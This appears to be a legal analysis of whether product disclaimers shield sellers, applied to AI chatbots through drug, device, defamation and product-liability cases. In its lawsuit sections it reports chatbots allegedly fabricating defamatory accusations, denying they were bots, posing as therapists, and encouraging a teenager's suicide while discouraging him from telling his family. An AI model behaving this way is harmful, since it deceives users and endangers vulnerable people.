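- Employees had to say "aroma", because "flavor" suggested that people put the product in their mouths. A former employee testified that using the wrong word would have got someone fired.
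- Ritchie told a shop owner that smoking the product would "knock you out" for a couple of hours. But when a federal drug agent asked whether he knew that people smoked it, he replied that he didn't know what buyers did with it and didn't want to know.

The court upheld the drug convictions, for which each man had received 20 years in prison. The two men had argued on appeal that prosecutors had not proved they knew the law treated their ingredient as a controlled substance. The judges counted the labels as evidence that the men did know, because the labels helped conceal the business.

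The same court overturned the men's fraud convictions. Prosecutors had charged that the label deceived buyers, but their own witnesses showed that the shops understood "potpourri" as code for a drug to smoke. A disclaimer can therefore fail to change a product's legal status even when it misleads no customers.

In related cases, prosecutors used the simpler charge of misbranding. The Drug Enforcement Administration's (DEA) *Two Sentenced For Drug Shipments* reports that Zencense products weighing at least 24 tons brought in more than $33 million. One defendant received two and a half years after pleading guilty to shipping misbranded drugs. The DEA's *Operator Of Store In Epsom Pleads Guilty To Misbranding Charge* (2016) describes a shopkeeper whose packets lacked adequate directions for use. A seller who denies a product's real use can hardly avoid this problem, because adequate directions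 would have to explain how to smoke a product labeled as not for smoking. Device law has a similar requirement, so if a court found that a chatbot was a medical device, a disclaimer of medical use could add to the maker's violations.

Some sellers of unapproved drugs use the phrase "for research only". The nearest case on such labels is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Seldon* (2010), in which a Nevada doctor injected patients with TRItox, a botulinum toxin whose supplier had marked the vials for research and not for human use. The court upheld the convictions of the doctor and a co-defendant because they had told patients the injections were genuine Botox and intended them to treat frown lines. The ruling is weak authority on research labels because it is not binding precedent and the court did not discuss the label. It does suggest that a supplier's disclaimer will not protect someone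 else who uses the product medically, such as a developer who builds a diagnostic service on a general AI model.

Research labels can also be accurate. Laboratories buy many chemicals and test kits that nobody uses on patients, and FDA rules require a "research use only" statement on diagnostic tests in early development.

### Laughing gas with no label at all

In June 2001 an undercover police officer bought balloons of nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, outside a rock concert at RFK Stadium in Washington. Prosecutors charged the sellers with distributing a misbranded drug. The sellers argued that a product's intended use is determined by its labels and advertising, and that their balloons had neither.

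In *United States v. Travia* (2001), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected that argument. Chief Judge Thomas Hogan reasoned that the sellers did not need labels because buyers could tell what they needed to know from the setting, and that the lack of a label might even strengthen the case against the sellers. The ruling reinstated charges that a magistrate judge had dismissed, so it assumed that the government's account was true and did not convict anyone.

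Under *Travia*, a seller cannot avoid drug law just by removing all the words from the packet, at least where the setting leaves only one explanation for the sale. Nitrous oxide also has an ordinary retail use. Cooks whip cream with small cartridges of it, and a kitchen shop could sell these without raising much suspicion. In another prosecution, according to an FDA account, agents who searched an Arizona business found cream cartridges alongside balloons, water pipes and "crackers", which open the cartridges. The seller went to prison for 15 months.

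### Cigarettes and e-cigarettes without health claims

Some sellers have avoided regulation because they made no claims about their products. In 1977 the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health asked the FDA to regulate cigarettes as drugs, because smokers use nicotine for its effects on the body. The FDA refused because the manufacturers made no health claims. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld that refusal in *Action on Smoking and Health v. Harris* (1980).

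The court accepted that consumers' behaviour could be evidence of a seller's intent, but set a high standard for cases that rest on it alone. Consumers had to be using the product "predominantly and in fact nearly exclusively" for the relevant purpose, and the campaigners had not shown this. The judges also cited an FDA official's 1934 testimony to Congress that a chiropractor's table would be covered only if its maker claimed it cured illnesses.

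This ruling is probably the most useful precedent for the maker of a general-purpose chatbot, but the judges were deferring to the FDA. They asked whether its decision not to regulate cigarettes was reasonable, and a decision to regulate them would have raised a different question. The near-exclusivity standard would also apply differently if the FDA combined evidence of use with evidence of design or promotion.

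In 1996 the FDA reversed its position and claimed authority over cigarettes, but the Supreme Court rejected the claim in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000). In a similar dispute over e-cigarettes, the FDA refused entry in 2009 to a shipment from NJOY, which said it sold its products for "smoking pleasure" and not to help people quit. In *Sottera, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2010), the D.C. Circuit upheld an order that stopped the agency from treating NJOY's e-cigarettes as drugs or devices.

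The reasoning in *Sottera* is specific to tobacco. Congress had passed a series of tobacco laws on the understanding that the FDA had no power over tobacco products without therapeutic claims. In 2009 Congress gave the agency separate authority over tobacco, so NJOY's lack of a health claim moved its products from one set of FDA rules to another. Because the evidence about the company was thin, the court noted that the FDA could still show that NJOY made therapeutic claims.

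Congress has passed no comparable series of laws for chatbots, so the maker of a health chatbot could not argue, as NJOY did, that Congress had deliberately kept its type of product out of drug and device law. But if the chatbot did fall outside device law, the FDA would have no other statute under which to regulate it.

### The E-meter and its court-ordered disclaimer

The E-meter is a battery-powered instrument that measures the skin's electrical resistance. Scientologists use it in a form of counselling called auditing, in which the subject holds two tin cans wired to the meter while the auditor asks questions and watches the needle. In 1963 the government seized more than 100 E-meters and about 20,000 pages of literature from the Founding Church of Scientology in Washington and its affiliates. The literature promised cures for illnesses including arthritis, asthma and ulcers.

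The Church of Scientology told the court that it already required everyone who took part in auditing to sign a disclaimer describing Scientology as a spiritual guide, "not treating or diagnosing human ailments of body or mind". It also pointed to passages in its literature that recommended sending people with physical illnesses to doctors.

In *Founding Church of Scientology v. United States* (1969), the D.C. Circuit reversed a jury verdict for the government. The judges found that much of the literature was religious doctrine, which the First Amendment prevented them from treating as product labelling because courts may not judge whether religious beliefs are true. The reversal did not rest on the signed disclaimer.

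In *United States v. Article or Device* (D.D.C. 1971), Judge Gerhard Gesell retried the case without a jury and ruled that the Church of Scientology's E-meter was a medical device because its promoters presented it as part of a process that cured disease. The church argued that the meter was harmless and cured nothing by itself, so nobody who understood it could intend it as a treatment. Gesell replied that a device need not be the only agent in a supposed cure. He also noted that anyone could buy an E-meter for $125 or pay $500 for 25 hours of auditing without being a church member, and that perhaps a third of the meters were in use without any religious supervision.

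Gesell found the E-meter misbranded but thought that destroying all the meters would interfere with religion. The order therefore allowed people to use them only for genuine religious counselling, and it added a disclaimer that was much more specific than the church's own:

- A visible notice on each E-meter had to state that it could not improve anyone's health, and that a court had condemned it for misrepresentation.
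- Every buyer and user had to sign a statement that they had read and understood the warning.
- Any literature about the E-meter or auditing had to carry a similar notice on its cover or title page, in letters of at least 11-point type.
- Nobody could sell an E-meter or use one in counselling without a written contract that included the notice.

Gesell treated the disclaimer as a supplement to restrictions on who could use the product. He would have preferred a lawsuit aimed at particular commercial practices, but the government had sued to condemn the products themselves. Legislators may face a similar situation with chatbots. If the First Amendment prevents a state from banning a kind of conversation, a required notice may be the strongest measure left.

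A separate case concerned E-meters the government had stopped at the border. According to *Church of Scientology v. Department of Health, Education & Welfare*, the Ninth Circuit held that a court could determine the E-meter's intended use from the church's publications without deciding whether its religious claims were true. Similarly, a regulator could show that a company intends its chatbot for medical use without proving any of its answers wrong.

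### Fortune-telling and "for entertainment only"

The phrase "for entertainment only" probably comes from laws against fortune-telling. New York makes it a misdemeanour to tell fortunes for a fee, or to claim occult powers to answer personal questions or lift curses. The law exempts anyone who does this as part of a show or exhibition "solely for the purpose of entertainment or amusement". Britain's Fraudulent Mediums Act of 1951 had a similar exemption until general consumer law replaced the Act in 2008.

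New York's exemption depends on what the performer does. A mind reader on a theatre stage qualifies without a disclaimer. A psychic who charges a grieving customer to remove a curse would have trouble qualifying even with a disclaimer, because the service is not a show and its purpose is not solely amusement. A disclaimer may still help a psychic in a civil dispute by making it harder for customers to argue that they expected real predictions.

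Such bans are also less secure than they were. In 2010 Maryland's highest court struck down a county ban on paid fortune-telling as a violation of free speech.

The exemption for shows does not help an AI company, because a chatbot that claims no occult powers does not break fortune-telling law. Microsoft borrowed wording that had a precise legal function in that law when it described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only". The wording would also have failed the New York test, since Microsoft promoted Copilot for business work.

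### The facts that decided these cases

The strongest common factor is whether the seller had a believable alternative explanation for the product. Getting high was the only plausible reason to pay $7.50 a gram for potpourri, or for a concertgoer to buy a balloon of laughing gas in a car park. Cigarette makers could say that people smoked for pleasure, and the courts accepted this even though the pleasure comes partly from a drug. The Scientologists' product had a genuine religious use as well as a commercial one, and the court let only the religious use continue.

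The price of a product and where it was sold mattered mainly as evidence about that explanation. Zencense's price would have meant little if the company had sold luxury home fragrances, but it avoided ordinary home goods stores because their customers would expect an air freshener.

Customers' expectations also affected the cases differently. Zencense's buyers understood the label as code, which supported the drug convictions and defeated the fraud charges. The E-meter's literature reached ordinary readers who might believe it, so Gesell read the claims as a layperson would.

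Private statements were strong evidence of intended use when the government could obtain them. The incense company's manager and Ritchie both gave prosecutors evidence that no label could offset. Action on Smoking and Health had no such evidence from the cigarette companies in 1980. By 1996 the FDA had internal industry documents about nicotine, but it still lost in the Supreme Court, which found that Congress had not given it authority over tobacco products.

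### The same test for a general-purpose chatbot

Unlike Zencense, a general-purpose chatbot has plausible uses other than the one its maker disclaims. People use it to write letters, fix code and plan meals. Its maker advertises to everyone, and a subscription costs the same whether or not the user asks about health. Under the standard in *Action on Smoking and Health*, evidence that many users ask medical questions would not be enough by itself to establish that the chatbot's intended use is medical, because medical use is nowhere near exclusive.

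That conclusion depends on treating the chatbot as one product. The healthy-lifestyle exclusion applies to software functions, so a regulator could look separately at a health section that invites users to upload test results. Nearly everyone who opens that section wants health information, though some only want help with diet or exercise. Another explanation is even less plausible for a customised chatbot with "doctor" in its name.

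The company's private records could be important evidence of intended use. Emails that describe users as patients, sales presentations for clinics, or growth targets for symptom questions would resemble the Zencense sales script. Tests of how accurately a model answers medical questions are more ambiguous. A company may run them because it wants to sell medical advice, or because it knows that people will ask anyway and wants to avoid harming them.

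The hidden instructions that a chatbot's maker writes to control what it says are much like a sales script. Instructions to analyse symptoms in detail but avoid the word "diagnosis" would resemble Zencense's ban on "flavor", because they change the vocabulary but not the function. Instructions not to choose between possible illnesses would instead support the maker's disclaimer, because they limit what the product does.

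These rulings leave open whether a chatbot's answers count as its maker's statements. Zencense's salespeople worked from a script and the church sold particular books, so the courts had fixed words to examine. A chatbot produces new wording for each user, and the company may never see it, so the company's test results may be the closest substitute for a fixed text.

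## Lawsuits in which AI companies relied on disclaimers

When someone sues over a chatbot's answer, the company usually cites its warnings and terms of use. The court must decide whether the company is responsible for its software's answer, and whether a warning about possible errors changes the result. The chatbot's regulatory category matters little in these private claims, because the dispute is over who should bear a loss that has already happened.

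### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, editor of the gun news site AmmoLand, asked ChatGPT about a legal complaint that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had filed against Washington state's attorney general. ChatGPT accurately summarised the passages he pasted in. When Riehl then supplied only a link to the document, ChatGPT replied that it could not open it. After Riehl made further attempts, it generated a summary that falsely said the foundation had accused the radio host Mark Walters in the complaint of embezzling its money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in a Georgia state court.

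In its motion to dismiss the case, OpenAI (2023) described several warnings that Riehl had received:

- A line directly below the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts."
- When users logged in, they had to click past a notice that the system "may occasionally generate misleading or incorrect information" and was "not intended to give advice".
- The terms of use told users to check the accuracy of output and not to treat the models as their only source of legal advice.
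- In the conversation itself, ChatGPT recommended a qualified lawyer and gave September 2021 as the end of its knowledge, long before the complaint existed.

OpenAI also argued that it had not published anything, because its terms present ChatGPT as a drafting tool and make users responsible for whatever they publish. The Gwinnett County Superior Court's January 2024 *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* gives no reasons. In May 2025, after the parties had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ended the case without a trial.

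The warnings mattered most in deciding whether the summary could be understood as fact. Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if someone could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). Cason considered how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood the summary. Riehl had seen the general disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses", and ChatGPT had just told him that it could not read the document. He sat on the foundation's board and realised within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog.

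Cason also found that OpenAI was not at fault. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and Cason refused to treat releasing a fallible product as negligence by itself. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The warnings again helped OpenAI, this time as evidence of care. The ABA Journal reports that Cason credited OpenAI with taking "extensive steps" to warn users and with leading the industry in reducing errors. Walters did not rebut OpenAI's expert on that point.

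The claim also failed on damages because Walters conceded that he had suffered none. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) describes the three grounds as independent, so OpenAI would have won even without its warnings.

AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) welcomes the ruling because it rewards companies that warn users and puts pressure on journalists to check what a chatbot tells them. But Goldman's blog points out that if disclaimers like OpenAI's are enough to defeat a defamation claim, all such claims against AI companies will fail.

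It would be surprising if a general warning were enough to defeat a libel claim, since a newspaper could hardly escape libel law by printing "our articles may contain errors" on every page. OpenAI's own brief quotes a test under which calling a story fiction does not settle the matter, and the court must look at whether readers could take the disputed passage as fact. A notice that output *may* be wrong is weaker than a fiction label, because it implies that the output is often right. The general warnings in *Walters* probably counted because of everything else Riehl knew. A reader who asked about a stranger and got a fluent, plausible accusation would not have that knowledge, so the same warnings might count for less.

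A person defamed by a chatbot usually has no chance to read the warning. OpenAI noted that Walters had accepted its terms, but most people whom a chatbot defames will not have agreed to them. A disclaimer can still help the company against their claims, because defamation depends on what the reader understood. A contract term that limits liability normally doesn't help against people who never agreed to it.

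### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Unlike Riehl, Jake Moffatt believed the chatbot and spent money because of it. In November 2022, on the day their grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page on the same site where the airline said it would not consider requests after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars, applied within the 90 days, and got no refund.

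The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Under Canadian law Moffatt had to prove that:

- the airline owed a duty of care;
- its statement was untrue or misleading;
- it made the statement negligently;
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement;
- the reliance caused a loss.

A disclaimer would normally affect whether a customer's reliance was reasonable, because someone who has seen a clear warning may have less reason to act without checking. Air Canada had no such warning in evidence. It argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

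The airline also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website. He rejected a defence based on the airline's tariff, its contract terms with passengers, because Air Canada had not produced the relevant terms. He awarded $650.88 in damages, for a total of $812.02 with interest and fees.

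Rivers did not rule that disclaimers never protect companies, though the case is often taken as proof that they don't. He never had to consider a notice above the chat window reading "answers may be wrong; see our fare rules". Such a notice might have made Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot less reasonable, but Rivers's remark about double-checking suggests that he would have been sceptical. The decision also comes from a small-claims body whose rulings do not bind other courts. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) concludes more cautiously that disclosure may limit an organisation's liability but that its protection "appears limited".

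A disclaimer is also harder to believe from an airline's chatbot than from ChatGPT. Air Canada sets its own fares, so customers expect its website to state them correctly. OpenAI had no special knowledge of the lawsuit Riehl asked about.

### Google's AI answers in Germany and the United States

Google puts AI Overviews, short generated summaries, above many of its search results. On 28 May 2026, a Munich regional court issued an interim injunction over false claims about two publishing companies in these summaries, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. One summary had described one of the publishers as running subscription scams.

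German law treats an ordinary search engine as an indirect participant, liable for a website's content only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains why the court refused to extend this protection to Google's AI overviews. An overview combines its sources into new statements that appear in none of them, so the court treated those statements as Google's own. The court also rejected Google's argument that users have a duty to verify, because an overview reads as a complete answer with no visible warning that it may be unreliable. Users being able to check the links therefore did not relieve Google of liability.

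For Judge Cason in Georgia, the likelihood that a reasonable reader would verify the output helped to show that it was not a statement of fact, whereas the Munich judges held that the statement was Google's whether or not readers checked it. The facts also differed, since Riehl had been shown repeated warnings. The German ruling leaves some room for a company to argue that a prominent warning would change the outcome.

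ASIS International reports that Google will appeal, and that the court also denied free-speech protection to algorithm-generated statements. Vetrugno lists three other German rulings from 2025 and 2026 on AI output. The courts applied different laws, but all accepted that a company can be directly responsible for such output. The ruling from an appeal court in Hamm may go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

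In the United States, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements that its AI products allegedly generated in 2025, including false accusations of rape, a criminal record and participation in the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. The Delaware Superior Court denied Google's motion to dismiss on 24 July 2026 (*Starbuck v. Google*). Google had mentioned that its AI tools carry a disclaimer about accuracy, but Starbuck's complaint did not discuss one. At this stage a Delaware judge accepts the facts alleged in the complaint and asks only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win, so Judge Meghan Adams did not have to decide whether the disclaimer protected Google. She also did not have to decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google assumed for the purposes of this motion that it can.

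If the case continues, Google will find it harder to rely on its disclaimer than OpenAI did. Starbuck alleges that one person came to him believing that he had joined the riot. He also says he warned Google repeatedly from December 2023 on, including through its legal department. A general warning to users does little to excuse a company that knows about a particular falsehood and lets its product repeat it. One weak point in Starbuck's evidence is his figure of more than 2.8 million people who received the false statements, which comes from Google's own AI. Google replied that he could not claim the system habitually produces falsehoods and then rely on its count.

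The Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric brought another defamation suit, against Google. By January 2026 the only ruling was a procedural one, that Google had waited too long to move the case to federal court (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app on which people talk with AI characters, including fictional heroes, celebrities and supposed professionals. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023 and became attached to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024.

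The app's chats displayed the line "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" The Verge (2024) reported that after Garcia sued, the company said every chat would carry an updated notice telling users they were not talking to a human. Garcia argued that the company should have made its disclaimers more prominent, but most of her proposals concerned the product itself. She wanted characters that did not speak in the first person, hesitate like a nervous human or insist that they were real.

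In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all the claims continue after the defendants moved to dismiss. She took the allegations as true, as the procedure requires. Her order does not discuss the "made up" notice, so it does not show whether the notice would have protected the company. But it does address several doctrines on which the value of any such notice depends.

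In Florida, as in most of the United States, strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product without proof of carelessness. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, so someone hurt copying a film stunt usually cannot sue the studio under strict liability. Judge Conway therefore treated Character.AI as a product for claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, its characters' human mannerisms and the absence of a way to block indecent content, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

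This classification affects how far a disclaimer protects the company. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, states that a seller's disclaimers and a buyer's waivers do not defeat a valid product liability claim for personal injury. If a court treats a chatbot as a service, the company can more easily argue that an "at your own risk" clause binds the user.

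The company also argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case, because its users have a right to receive the characters' speech. Conway agreed that it could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games but had not explained why words that a language model strings together express anything.

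A failure-to-warn claim requires proof that a proper warning would have prevented the harm. In Florida, a plaintiff who never read the product's label usually loses, because a better label would not have helped, and so does a plaintiff who already knew the danger. The founders argued that Garcia should have described a habit of reading warnings or restricting her son's devices. Conway found no authority for that requirement and accepted Garcia's statement that she would have kept him off the app if she had known the danger.

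A warning also has to address the relevant danger. "Everything Characters say is made up" warns users not to believe a character's statements, but it doesn't warn parents that a child may become dependent on the character, or that the character may respond badly when the child mentions suicide. Until August 2024 the app was rated suitable for ages 12 and up, which would have reassured parents who checked.

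**Design defect.** A product's design may be defective even if its warning is clear. The *Restatement (Third)* requires a safer design, where one is reasonably available, rather than a warning that leaves a significant risk. Florida follows the older *Restatement (Second)*, which is more favorable to manufacturers on this point. Under one of its comments, a product is not defective if it carries a warning and is safe for anyone who follows it. That rule fits a chainsaw better than a companion app, because a 14-year-old could accept that Daenerys was fictional and still become dependent on her.

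**Deception.** In her claim under Florida's consumer protection law, Garcia alleged that many characters denied being chatbots when users asked, and that others had labels such as "Psychologist" and "Therapist". Conway found these allegations specific enough. She noted that Garcia had not alleged that Sewell believed the therapist characters were licensed, but Garcia had alleged that he thought the characters were real. A chatbot's denials can undercut a notice at the edge of the screen, because users read them in the conversation, in answer to a direct question.

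**Contracts with minors.** In most US states, a person under 18 can disaffirm (cancel) a contract. Garcia disputed that Sewell had any contract with the company and disaffirmed any that existed. Because of that dispute, Conway let Garcia pursue an alternative claim for the return of the benefit the company got from Sewell's fees and data, but she did not rule on whether the terms were valid. Another mother told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that Character.AI had forced her family into private arbitration under terms that her son supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100. Courts have disagreed about whether a minor who used a service can reject its arbitration clause, so such terms can help a company even when they are open to challenge.

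Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and the claims against Google's parent company, Alphabet, which Garcia had agreed to drop. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early wins like this might give plaintiffs false hope. The case did not get far enough to test this. Garcia's suit and four related ones settled in principle in January 2026 on confidential terms, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*.

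### Raine v. OpenAI and later suits over suicide

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months. They alleged that the chatbot encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Their claims include design defect, failure to warn and negligence.

In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI relied partly on its terms of use. It attributed Adam's death in part to his misuse of ChatGPT. It pointed out that the terms barred under-18s from using the service without a parent's consent, prohibited its use for self-harm, and forbade users to bypass its safeguards. It cited the clause under which people use ChatGPT at their sole risk and agree not to treat its output as their only source of truth. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than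 100 times.

The strongest argument for OpenAI is that a company cannot control everything a determined user does, and that a person who deliberately evades a safeguard bears some responsibility. The referrals to help are also better evidence for OpenAI than its terms of use, because they appeared in the conversation when Adam raised the subject.

But product liability law generally excuses a manufacturer only for misuse that it could not reasonably foresee, and a rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm suggests that OpenAI foresaw that use. The age rule has a similar weakness, because a company that knows teenagers use its product without permission would struggle to claim that it could not foresee a particular teenager doing so. The 100 referrals may help the Raines as well as OpenAI, because the Raines could argue that a system able to recognise the danger so often should have ended the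 conversations or alerted someone. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges.

Lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI in November 2025, four of them over suicides and three over delusions or other psychological harm. Several concern adults, such as Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old graduate in Texas. An adult cannot cancel a contract on grounds of age, so OpenAI's terms are a better defence in those cases than in *Raine*. They may still not excuse serious fault. California courts, for example, generally refuse to enforce a term that releases a company in advance from liability for gross negligence.

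Terms of use are weakest as a defense when the victim never used the product. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her son's paranoid delusions before he killed her and himself. Because Adams had accepted no terms and seen no warnings, OpenAI cannot argue that she assumed the risk, though it can still dispute that ChatGPT caused the killing.

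### Nippon Life v. OpenAI and unlicensed advice

In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois. According to the insurer, a woman who had settled a disability benefits dispute with it asked ChatGPT about her lawyer's advice, dismissed the lawyer and then used ChatGPT to try to reopen the case. Nippon Life says it had to respond to many meritless court filings. It accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, abusing the legal process and practising law without a licence, and it seeks its costs and $10 million in punitive damages. OpenAI said the complaint had no merit.

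The insurer, like Adams, was never a ChatGPT user in this dispute, so the woman's promise to check the output does not bind it. A disclaimer is also an odd defence to a charge of practising without a licence. An unlicensed person who drafts legal motions for strangers is doing more than providing information, even if they add "this is not legal advice", though the line may be accurate for someone who explains how settlements usually work. The insurer can therefore argue that tailored help with a particular lawsuit is legal practice regardless of OpenAI's terms. New York's bill S7263 would make a similar principle law.

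OpenAI has good arguments that don't depend on its disclaimers. The woman chose to file the papers, and judges have ways to deal with people who file bad ones. Blanchard and colleagues note that when lawyers have submitted citations fabricated by AI systems, courts have treated the errors as the lawyers' own failure to verify. People have also long been allowed to represent themselves with the help of books and forms. A court might accept these arguments without deciding whether a chatbot can practise law.

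### Decisions, preliminary rulings and settlements

Some of these cases are much stronger evidence about disclaimers than others. A judgment decides the dispute, at least until an appeal. When a court refuses to dismiss a case, it finds only that the plaintiff could win if the allegations prove true. A settlement doesn't decide any legal question.

| Case | How the disclaimer or terms figured | Status |
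|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Warnings helped defeat the claim, alongside other grounds | Judgment for OpenAI, 2025 |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Correct page elsewhere was no defence; contract terms not in evidence | Damages against the airline, 2024 |
| Munich ruling on AI Overviews | Users' ability to verify was no defence | Interim injunction against Google, 2026 |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | Google mentioned a disclaimer that was not in the complaint | Allowed to proceed, July 2026 |
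| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Order did not discuss the notice | Allowed to proceed in 2025, then settled |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | OpenAI pleaded its terms as a defence | A defence raised, not a ruling |
| *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* | The insurer was not a party to the terms it would face | Allegations in a complaint |

Only the first three rows contain decisions on the merits or on an injunction. None of these decisions came from a country's highest court or concerned a death or physical injury. General product law strongly supports the claim that a warning cannot cure a chatbot's defective design, but the order in *Garcia* did not apply that principle to a chatbot.

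Settlements may also distort the record of how well disclaimers work. Starbuck's earlier defamation suit against Meta settled in August 2025 and *Garcia* settled a few months later, while *Walters*, in which the plaintiff admitted that he had lost nothing, went to judgment. Companies have good reason to fight weak claims and pay to end sympathetic ones. If that pattern continues, published decisions will make disclaimers look more protective than they would be in the cases that companies prefer to settle.

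## Enforcement by regulators and state attorneys general

A private plaintiff usually has to suffer a loss before suing, but a regulator can act as soon as a product's function seems to differ from its label. Regulators also choose which companies to pursue. The FDA's dispute with WHOOP is unusually informative because the agency publicly explained why a clear disclaimer did not change its view.

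### WHOOP's blood-pressure feature

WHOOP, a Boston company, sells a fitness band by subscription. In May 2025 it announced Blood Pressure Insights, which estimates the wearer's blood pressure each morning. According to SGB Online, the wearer first calibrates the band with an ordinary cuff, and the software then makes its estimates from heart rate and blood flow during sleep. In a prominent disclaimer in the announcement, WHOOP stated that the feature "is not a medical device and cannot diagnose or manage medical conditions" and told readers never to delay medical care because of the estimates. The consultancy The FDA Group reproduces the disclaimer in its newsletter, *FDA Warning Letter Breakdown*.

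FDA staff met the company twice that month. WHOOP argued that the feature fell under the healthy-lifestyle exclusion that Congress created in 2016. The FDA rejected that argument in its July *Warning Letter WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2025). It reasoned that a blood-pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, and noted that it had cleared other monitors whose labels never mentioned diagnosis.

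The FDA also cited evidence specific to WHOOP. The app displayed the estimate on a gauge with green, yellow and orange zones, and the website listed the feature as an example of "medical-grade" insights. The agency found the disclaimers "insufficient to outweigh" the product's design. Some people were also using the feature to monitor their hypertension, which in the agency's view showed that the disclaimers did not work. The FDA therefore gave the disclaimers less weight in classifying the product because they had failed to warn users effectively, although a disclaimer's effectiveness as a warning and a product's classification are usually separate questions.

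The FDA wrote that even if the feature had a wellness purpose, it would be too risky to fall under the wellness policy. A falsely low estimate might reassure someone with hypertension, who might then attribute a high reading at the doctor's office to nerves.

WHOOP's chief executive, Will Ahmed, called the action "misguided", and the company compared the feature to tracking breathing rate. Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported that the company refused in August to disable the feature.

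Some specialists also thought the FDA had gone too far. Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025) pointed out in *Blood Pressure Rising* that heart rate and blood oxygen are as closely associated with disease as blood pressure is, yet companies had sold wellness products that measure them for years. Karow (2026), a consultant, observed in *WHOOP, There It Is* that the FDA's logic would turn bathroom scales into medical devices because weight is associated with obesity. She also criticised the FDA for giving no details about how many people were monitoring their hypertension with the feature.

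The scales objection is a good one, and it suggests that an association with disease should not be enough by itself to make a product a medical device. But the FDA had other evidence. Karow thought that WHOOP relied too heavily on disclaimers and that the phrase "medical-grade" probably decided the matter against it. She found the subscription tiers even more damaging, because WHOOP sold its blood-pressure estimates in the same top tier as medical features that the FDA had cleared.

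No judge resolved the disagreement. In a 2012 case about ear candles, the D.C. Circuit held that FDA warning letters are not final decisions that companies can challenge in court. WHOOP could appeal within the agency or wait for the FDA to sue.

In January 2026, the FDA's new wellness guidance accepted blood-pressure estimates from non-invasive sensors under certain conditions. Six months earlier, the agency had written that estimating blood pressure "is not a low-risk function". Congress had not amended the law in between. The guidance kept part of the earlier reasoning by excluding products that claim to be medical or clinical grade.

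The FDA closed the case in June 2026 with *Closeout Letter WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026). It said it did not intend to enforce device requirements against the feature "as modified", citing both the new guidance and WHOOP's changes to the feature and its labelling. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that WHOOP had adjusted the boundaries on the dial so that nobody would think it classified blood pressure clinically. The company described the changes to Fierce Biotech as "purely visual". Karow had noted in January that WHOOP had also dropped the "medical-grade" wording.

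WHOOP's case is therefore weak evidence that a disclaimer can keep a product out of device law. The company had a disclaimer from the start, and the FDA sent it the letter anyway. The outcome changed only after the agency revised its policy and the company revised how it presented the feature. The FDA also did not say that the feature had stopped being a device, so a future policy could revive the dispute.

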